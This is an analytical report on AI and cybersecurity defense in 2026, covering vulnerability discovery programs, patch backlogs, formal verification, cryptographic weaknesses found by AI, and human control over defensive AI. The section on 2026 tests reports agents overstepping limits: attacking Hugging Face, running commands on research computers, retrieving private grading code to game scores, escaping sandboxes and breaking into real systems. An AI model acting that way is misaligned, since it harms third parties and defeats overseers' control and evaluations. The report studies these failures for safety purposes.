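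Glasswing's actual coverage is hard to estimate. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organizations, but these include the makers of the main operating systems and browsers, and one fix by Apple protects every iPhone that installs it. Glasswing may therefore cover a large share of the software people use every day. Other software is harder to protect. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to abandoned software packages, small teams and local governments, which may lack the tools or expertise to respond.

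### Do the programs favor large companies?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for AI companies to control their most dangerous models while still selling them. Selective access also gives these companies power over other businesses. For example, Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, while a competitor without Mythos had to use a weaker model. Partners also had reason to become paying customers, because Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out.

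Smaller defenders may lose out even if nobody intends it. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting access can widen the gap between well-funded organizations and everyone else. O'Shei adds that big companies depend on open-source projects whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. These maintainers may be flooded with reports from other people's AI without having the same tools themselves. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that government agencies and critical infrastructure seemed less involved than large technology firms, and that AI companies lack the government's classified threat information.

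The developers' main reply is that fixing widely used software protects everyone who uses it, including people who have never heard of the early-access program. IAPS accepts this. It is a good reason to give Microsoft and the Linux Foundation early access, but such fixes do little for an organization that runs its own unusual software or can't install updates quickly.

The developers also cite their funding for smaller defenders. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August it added $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

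These are large sums, but most of Anthropic's support, and at least part of OpenAI's, consists of the company's own product. Anthropic's first offer included $25 of credits for every dollar of cash. Credits can pay for AI to find flaws and draft patches, but they don't give volunteer maintainers more time to review the results. When GPT-5.4-Cyber was OpenAI's main security model, the researchers in Lawfare complained that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organizations that needed it most. OpenAI later offered training and technical support, which addresses this complaint better than more credits would have.

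## Has AI made software safer so far?

By late 2026, AI had helped make Firefox and some other widely used programs safer. But in software that volunteers maintain, it was finding flaws much faster than people could fix them. It had also begun to find weaknesses in encryption that will take years to replace.

### More flaws than people can fix

On May 22, 2026, Anthropic reported that the first partners in Project Glasswing, roughly 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and thought Claude Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

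The clearest evidence that flaws are being fixed comes from Mozilla. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. Firefox normally updates itself, so these fixes probably reached most users quickly. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had a fix, but it gave indirect evidence, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches.

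Anthropic gave much fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as serious, meaning high or critical. People then had to do the rest of the work:

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number by May 22, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
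| Real flaws among those | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that were also serious | 1,094 |
| Flaws that maintainers had heard about | 530 |
| Flaws with a patch | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked, because some maintainers preferred to get reports directly.)

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. About nine in ten of the candidates checked were real flaws, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic projected from these results that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be real and serious as the ones checked first.

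Work piled up at each stage. About 4,450 serious candidates were waiting for somebody to check them, 827 confirmed flaws for Anthropic to report them, and 455 reported flaws for a patch. Checking had the longest queue, but hiring more people to check would have moved the queue to the maintainers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports of serious and less serious flaws to 281 projects, according to a dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. That is nearly six reports per project, which would take a team more than eleven weeks to fix one at a time if each took two weeks.

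The dashboard listed 97 patches, about 6 percent of the 1,596 reports. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says this is less than 1 percent of everything the program had found. But it treats the reports as part of the partners' 10,000 flaws, and Anthropic counted the two separately. The 6 percent was also an early figure, because many projects were still within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw.

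The security company Trail of Bits got a higher share of bugs fixed in a similar campaign. It reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23 percent, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. Trail of Bits often proposes a fix itself, which saves the maintainers work. But its count also extends to a later date than Anthropic's, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

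Companies that scanned their own code patched vulnerabilities much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that then used a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this is because these companies could change the code themselves, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a confidential reporting process. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes those volunteers as under more stress than ever, partly because of the number of AI-generated bug reports. A weaker model may therefore do more good when a program's owner uses it than the strongest model does when an outsider uses it.

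### What attackers have done

Disclosing a flaw can make people less safe for a while. For 13 years, Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs, contained a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server. Root, a company that sells patches, credits Mythos with finding the flaw and says attackers were exploiting it nine days after its disclosure. Root counted more than 7,500 exposed servers. Many other Glasswing fixes also protect people only if server operators install them. AhnLab's *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)* lists the web server NGINX and the social network software Mastodon among the affected products.

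Nine days was not unusually fast, though. The security company Mandiant had found that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that drop happened before AI models could write useful exploits, so a short gap between disclosure and attack isn't by itself evidence that attackers used AI.

A few cases that AI companies have investigated provide better evidence of AI's role. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported Anthropic's 2025 warning that AI was enabling cybercrime. That August, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. In November, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the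 work, though some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining were invalid.

Anthropic could describe these attacks because it can see how customers use its models. Nobody has the same view of a criminal who runs a downloaded model on rented computers. The known cases therefore probably understate how much attackers use AI, and the gap may have grown as free models became better at hacking. (AI models also broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, without a criminal directing them.)

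Governments expect AI to help some defenders and leave others behind. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted a growing divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that become more vulnerable. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (November 2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. According to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, the Five Eyes agencies expect such attacks within months and told company boards that leaders must not only have security controls but also be confident that they would work in a real incident.

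In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies also warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They expected attacks to become more frequent and more complicated, but wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some of the signatories sell both AI and protection against AI-enabled attacks. All of these warnings are forecasts, so they are weak evidence about how many attacks AI has already made possible.

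### Proofs instead of tests

People cannot be sure that no flaws are left, however many they fix. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code has a stated property, can rule out a whole class of flaws.

For example, suppose a program reads a number *n* from a file and stops if *n* is greater than 100. Otherwise it writes *n* characters into a block of memory with 100 places, numbered 0 to 99. The characters fill places 0 to *n* − 1. Since *n* is at most 100, the last place filled is at most 99, so no file can make the program write outside the block. If the programmer had allowed *n* to be 101, the last character would go to place 100 and the proof would fail, but testing might miss the error because nobody tried 101.

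A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models. It does no harm if they make things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

People rarely used formal verification before because it took so much expert labor. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

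Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much cheaper method. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). All were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing. Each fuzz test has an entry point, which is a short program that feeds an input to the library. Claude turned the tests into proofs about these entry points.

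EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that, for 239 entry points, the program will finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. No fuzzer could try every such input, since even a one-kilobyte file can have 2^8192 different contents. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In some libraries it had to fix bugs before it could prove anything, because the statements it was trying to prove were false until then.

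Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is about 750,000 lines per entry point, almost four times the length of the proof for all of seL4. But Claude proved only that certain test programs don't crash, which is much weaker than the seL4 team's proof that its code does what a detailed specification requires. So although AI has made one useful kind of proof far easier to produce, the project isn't evidence that AI can do 123 times the 20 person-years of work that went into seL4.

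The proofs also leave out much of what can go wrong in practice. An application may use a library in ways that the test programs do not. The proofs assume a simplified RISC-V processor running Linux, but most phones and laptops use other processors. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time. Somebody also has to redo them when the code changes.

A program can be insecure without crashing. One bug Trail of Bits reported caused go-jose, a library that checks digital signatures, to accept forged ones. To rule that out, somebody would have to state precisely which signatures are valid and then prove that the library accepts no others. AI can write the proof, but people still have to decide whether the statement covers what they care about.

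*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs with fewer than 200,000 lines of code, and planning how to get people to use the verified versions. It also recommends other measures that work sooner and on larger programs. This seems right for the next few years, because the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines.

### HAWK, a weakness found in time

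Encryption is harder to repair than most software. A program's maintainers can correct a mistake by themselves, but an encryption method works only if both ends of a connection support it. Everyone has to add the new method before anyone can safely drop the old one, and some equipment has the old method built into its chips. Finding a weakness before people start using a method therefore makes it much easier to fix.

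HAWK is a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature methods now in use. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how the AI model Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

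HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who found a certain symmetry in the grid could use it to attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Two copies of the model worked on this; one stopped too early, and the other found the symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of an attack from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions is still impractical. But to be as secure as its designers intended, HAWK would need keys twice as long, which would remove much of its appeal.

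Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, PostQuantum.com reported. Nobody had to change a working system.

People were again slower at checking than AI was at finding. Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it. But in about a week Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. (The attack does not break full AES.)

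The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to learn to break encryption. Organizations are now replacing their old encryption methods, so AI can test the new ones while there is still time to change them. This is reassuring for the new methods, but the old ones still protect a lot of data.

### The December weaknesses

On December 2, 2026, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses that AI had found in cryptography already in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, in which the two companies said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before going public. They did not name the affected methods or say how they had found the weaknesses.

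Nobody has described this as an emergency for the public. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NCSC confirmed on the same day that the discovery was new and valid. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance.

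The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, new methods that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Mowshowitz notes that they and six other large technology companies called for a rapid switch. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Most organizations will take longer. In June, President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Britain kept its 2030 deadline for high-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. The new methods already exist, so defenders don't have to use any of their lead to invent them, but a lead of four to seven months over Chinese developers is far too short for a switch that takes years.

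About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse. That is encouraging, but a few big websites and browsers account for much of the traffic. A controller in a power station sends very little data and may be much harder to update. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the National Security Agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

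Delay also does harm that no later repair can undo, because spies are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them one day. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old method in *z* years, some secrets will leak whenever

*x* + *y* > *z*

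A hospital that needs four years to switch encryption and must keep its records secret for ten years needs its current encryption to last fourteen years. The December discoveries may have reduced *z*, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Keeping the details secret makes it harder for attackers to use the weaknesses, and so many systems are affected that no small group of maintainers could fix them quietly. But a company that doesn't know which methods are weak can't easily decide what to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive systems to remove several methods, without saying whether any of them is broken.

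The weaknesses also may not stay secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably can too, and they now know there is something to look for. The NSA is an awkward first recipient because it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it could use the weaknesses before other countries have switched. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the agency was also trying to slow AI development.

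The new methods may also turn out to have weaknesses. Days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published theoretical work on the lattices behind some post-quantum standards. It found no practical danger but gave less reason for long-term confidence in them. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) therefore advises organizations to keep pace with cryptography that is changing faster than they are used to. Agility means building systems so that their owners can replace one encryption method without replacing everything else. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) suggests that agility is a better measure of readiness than faith in any single method.

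### Who is ahead?

Defenders appear to be ahead where a program's owner can both change the code and send the update to users, as Mozilla can, but they are behind where repairs depend on volunteers or on replacing equipment. Nobody has published the figures needed to determine whether AI has made software safer overall.

Counts of installed fixes would help more than further counts of discovered vulnerabilities. It would also help to know whether organizations with early access suffer fewer successful attacks than similar organizations without it. Anthropic chose partners partly for their importance and security, so a simple comparison could mislead. A fairer test would compare each partner with organizations that met the same requirements but joined later.

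The total number of flaws matters too. If a program has few, attackers would probably have found many of the ones that defenders fix, but if it has thousands, attackers can use others. Two independent searches of the same program would give a rough estimate of the total. If one finds 200 flaws and the other finds 150, with 100 in common, the estimate is 200 × 150 / 100, or 300, and fixing all 250 known flaws would leave about 50. With only 10 in common, the estimate is 3,000, and fixing all 340 known flaws would leave almost nine-tenths unfixed. The real total would be higher if both searches tended to find the same easy flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI could make this comparison confidentially by having their models search the same programs.

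## Must the defending AI be an autonomous agent, and who controls it?

If AI finds flaws faster than people can check and fix them, the obvious remedy is to let AI do more of the work without human approval. The safety of this depends on how reliably AI stays within its task, and the defense-first strategies make very different assumptions about that.

### What each strategy assumes

Drexler relies on AI services that do bounded work while people choose the strategy. People also guide and monitor the work, but they don't have to take part in every step. He expects this to work without a general solution to alignment, but the services must stay within their bounds.

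Many of the defenses Buterin favors, such as air filters, hardly raise the issue because they don't make decisions. Where AI is used, he wants people to stay closely involved. In a post quoted by MyToken, he complains that developers try to make AI as "agentic" as possible, and argues that more human input gives better results and is "better for safety". He would rather have open-weight models that are good at editing than ones that only create things from scratch.

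The entente strategy requires far more of AI. In Amodei's example, millions of AI workers plan military strategy and design weapons. Democratic governments would command them, but their commands are of little use unless the AI reliably obeys. The leading developer therefore has to solve alignment before the coalition starts to depend on its lead. Plan C requires the same of a company.

Cyber defenders already use agents. The finalist systems in DARPA's contest ran unattended for days, and CodeMender writes patches by itself, although Google's staff choose the programs and review the patches. This is close to Drexler's arrangement, in which people are involved at the beginning and end and AI works alone in between.

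### What pushes defenders toward autonomy

Attackers are automating too. In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Each company had to defend itself against one person who could attack them all.

Speed matters more for some defensive tasks than for others. In 2023 attackers took five days on average to exploit a newly published flaw, so an hour spent approving a patch used less than 1 percent of the available time. An attacking agent already inside a network might copy everything valuable within that hour.

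The number of flaws is a weaker argument for autonomy than it may seem, because reviewers can divide the work. At two hours for each of the 6,202 serious candidate flaws that Mythos Preview flagged in open-source software, one person would need about six years, but sixty people could finish in a little over five weeks. Experts may be hard to find, but that is a reason to train and pay more of them before removing them from the review.

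The cost of waiting for approval can be compared with the cost of a mistake. Suppose an AI system reports an attack and wants to disconnect the affected machines. The report is a false alarm with probability *q*, and acting on a false alarm costs *M*. If the attack is real, it does damage *D* every hour, and a person needs *t* hours to review the report. If the reviewer catches every false alarm, the review is worth the delay when

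*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *D* × *t*

Suppose one report in ten is false and a review takes half an hour. Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake costs $200, while a real intruder does $10,000 of damage an hour. On average, waiting for the review saves $20 but allows $4,500 of damage, so the AI should disconnect the laptop at once. Disconnecting a hospital's whole network by mistake might cost $5 million, while a real attack does $200,000 of damage an hour. Waiting then saves $500,000 on average but allows $90,000 of damage, so the AI should wait for the review.

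Waiting becomes harder to justify as attacks get faster, which raises *D*, and as the AI gets more accurate, which lowers *q*. But the calculation assumes that the worst the AI can do is disconnect the wrong machines.

### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Drexler expects competition to force people to give up some decisions, which he calls tactical. Missile defense and financial trading already happen too fast for a person to approve each move, and a side that insisted on approval would lose. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less clear criteria, but they also leave more time. He considers the arguments for giving AI control of strategy "surprisingly weak", because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options and let a person choose.

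In an emergency, he says, a leader short of time could glance down the list and pick an option by instinct. He adds that people can approve a fast response in advance, as American planners did when they spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that includes immediate counterstrikes.

Nuclear strategy also shows the danger of approving a plan in advance, however. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. A plan approved in advance can fail in situations the planners didn't foresee, and safety sometimes depends on a person hesitating to carry it out.

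The list of options an AI gives a leader can also be misleading. Drexler suggests training an adviser to predict the results of each option rather than to get its advice accepted, so that it isn't rewarded for manipulating anyone. He concedes that competition may still favor AI that produces appealing messages. A leader who cannot judge the options independently also does not really control the decision.

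Officials may also have less time for strategic decisions than Drexler thought. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described a wave of serious flaws that AI had found in the internet's core infrastructure, which some people were calling "Black October". In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects one such emergency after another, each with a rush to use a new capability for good before somebody misuses it. He expects the emergencies to overlap, and governments to make much of their AI policy in the middle of them. Each decision might allow a week of thought on its own, but officials may face ten in the same week.

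Even so, the distinction is useful if it takes into account how costly a mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Applied to cyber defense, it gives roughly this division:

| Task | Should AI act alone? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Search code for flaws | Yes | Searching changes nothing, and people can check the results |
| Write and test an exploit | Only in a sealed environment | The exploit could damage real systems |
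| Draft a patch | Yes | Nobody has to install it |
| Publish a patch for a popular program | No | A bad patch could break millions of machines, and review takes little of the available time |
| Disconnect one infected machine | Yes, under rules set in advance | Minutes matter, and staff can reconnect it |
| Shut down a hospital's network | Rarely | A mistake could cost lives |
| Strike back at an attacker's computers | No | They may belong to an innocent third party |
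| Decide whom to monitor and what to protect first | No | There is time, and people disagree about the aims |

Most of the work that has piled up since Glasswing began consists of tasks where AI can safely prepare something for a person to approve. A defender can therefore get much of the benefit of AI without letting it make the final decision.

### What happened in the tests of 2026

Writing and testing exploits caused the most trouble. In July, OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. On July 19, five agents built on the others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers,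 according to OpenAI's account, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to defenders, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

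In September OpenAI lost control of an agent that escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), though it had already had a serious warning in July.

These incidents count against Drexler's reliance on bounded tasks. An evaluation is about as bounded as a task can be, with a definite end and a score, yet hundreds of agents went far outside it to learn about the score. Drexler could reply that his services also have limited resources, and that these agents had more access than anyone intended. That is fair, but safety then depends on how well developers enforce those limits, and here the limits failed even though some of the world's most experienced developers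 built them.

The incidents are weaker evidence about everyday defensive work, because the agents were being tested on their ability to attack. An agent that drafts patches doesn't need to break into another company. It is also hard to estimate the risk per task from the number of break-ins without knowing how many tests ended without incident. But defensive work overlaps heavily with these tests, because a defender often has to write a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. A security team that runs Mythos 5 against a copy of its own network is doing what Anthropic's testers did, probably with less experience of what can go wrong.

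Newer models stay within their sandbox more reliably. When Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. This is a large improvement in a few months, but defenders run agents many times. If each task carried an independent 3.1 percent risk, the chance of at least one such incident in 100 tasks would be about 96 percent. The real risk is presumably lower, because a defender would not weaken the sandbox on purpose.

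It is also hard to know how far to trust the lower figure. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. AISI found that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in one of its alignment evaluations. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently at work. (In Anthropic's four incidents the error ran the other way, since the models treated real systems as part of a test.)

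*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes Axios reporting that internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had made staff question whether some of them could ever be released safely. Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. These are anonymous accounts of private discussions, so they are evidence of worry and not of a particular fault. But they point to a difficulty for differential access, because defenders would want the strongest model most when attackers are about to get something similar, and that may be the model its developer is least able to control.

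### Can people keep up with superintelligence?

Buterin objects to autonomous AI both for safety reasons and because he wants people to keep their power to act. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses what he calls "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away anyone's freedom or agency. A mask that someone chooses to wear would qualify, but an AI that locked people indoors during an epidemic would not, even if it saved more lives.

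He does not expect tools to be enough forever. In *My techno-optimism* he argues that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to catch every small group with a few laptops. If the superintelligence thinks a thousand times faster than people do, no number of people using tools by hand could match it. He proposes combining people and machines much more closely, beginning with brain-computer interfaces. FXStreet (2023) reports that these would cut the round-trip time for a message between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, helping people keep "meaningful agency" over the world.

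This is the most speculative part of his philosophy. Faster communication solves only part of the problem. Suppose a person thinks about a decision for a minute and spends five seconds reading and typing. A perfect interface would save less than 8 percent of that time. During the minute of thought, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would do the equivalent of almost 17 hours of thinking. To keep up, people would also have to think faster, which would require far deeper changes to the brain.

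A brain-computer interface would also be something new to defend, because a hacker who broke into one might influence its owner's choices. By d/acc's standards, the device would have to be very secure and under its user's control before it could protect anyone's agency. It is unlikely to be ready in time if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, so for now Buterin's case depends on tools and on people using them deliberately.

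### The charge that developers plan to hand over control

In autumn 2026 critics accused AI developers, and Anthropic in particular, of planning to give up human control altogether. The writer Ruxandra Teslo calls this view "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who disliked this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence exists. Ball calls the view the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson, he told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share it because they think this outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

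Teslo quotes one defender of this idea, Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts anyone could ever establish that the AI was benevolent, and asks where most of humanity would have consented. Alexander's condition is demanding, and under Plan C a company would have to meet it within the few months before its rivals caught up.

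Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her evidence includes unnamed sources, an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and remarks by Amodei. He had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had added that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

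Amodei called the accusation absurd and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern, but thinks letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He also cited his earlier essays and interviews supporting democratic oversight, though *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his post did not address the remarks that prompted the dispute.

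The evidence does not support the claim that Amodei wants AI to rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. He also thought the original report uncharitable, since everyone who uses an AI programming agent lets it make some decisions. Commercial rivalry may also have played a part, because Anthropic had gone public only a week earlier.

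But Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is hard to maintain in defense. An AI that disconnects an infected computer is doing a task. If the same AI can disconnect any company, hospital or ministry in the country faster than anyone can object, it holds a power that people would normally expect a government to answer for, even if each of its decisions is tactical. This might happen because, as Amodei remarked about autonomous weapons, each side fears the other will automate first.

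People could also keep formal authority but lose the ability to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Officials could then still approve every defensive measure without understanding it.

Drexler expected senior leaders to keep their authority, because giving up more of it would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. Public statements in 2026 fit his prediction. Sam Altman called gradually handing over control to AI a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's top AI executive, said that people should not be okay with it. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also rejected it. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon was less confident. He argued that betting on AI had been the best predictor of success for decades, and that organizations end up giving more of themselves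 to it whatever their original goal. Both could be right, since Drexler's argument is about what leaders would choose and roon's is about which organizations win. In that case, the leaders who keep control might lose to those who don't.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposes that people use AI to monitor and control other AI, which amounts to a defense-first strategy for this problem. The aligned systems would stay ahead of the misaligned ones and use that advantage to keep them too weak to endanger the world. This is Drexler's defended world, except that AI would also have to guard the defending AI. According to Mowshowitz, Barak admits that the current path will not achieve this, and that his plan would need a cap on the rate of progress that he does not know how to set. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies reject handover without having a better plan. The only alternative he considers no worse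 than handover is not building superintelligence.

A more modest step would be to measure how much control people still have. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September, but that figure doesn't show how much of the code anyone read. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wants the government to require reports on how far companies have automated their own work. OpenAI's proposed first limit on superintelligence would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That would be a sensible condition for defensive AI too, but as Constantin points out, the proposal does not name anyone to check whether it is met.

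## Should defensive AI be held by a few or spread widely?

Even if people stay in charge of defensive AI, someone has to decide how widely to share it. Drexler argues in section 34 of his 2019 report that AI services could be held by a few organizations or by many, because automated research involves much the same tasks whether one organization does all of it or hundreds share it. Concentrating the strongest capabilities makes them easier to control. Drexler also mentions giving organizations complementary capabilities, so that each depends on the others and can see some of what they are doing. He doesn't say which arrangement he prefers.

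### The case for a few holders

Bostrom made the best-known argument for strong central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or gray (both helpful and harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in ten million wanted to use such a weapon, the world would have about 800 attackers.

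Bostrom thinks the world as now organized could not survive this, because governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing something forbidden, and no global authority can reliably stop governments. Survival would take extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He acknowledges that a system with these powers could also become a lasting tyranny, so he treats his argument as one consideration to weigh against others.

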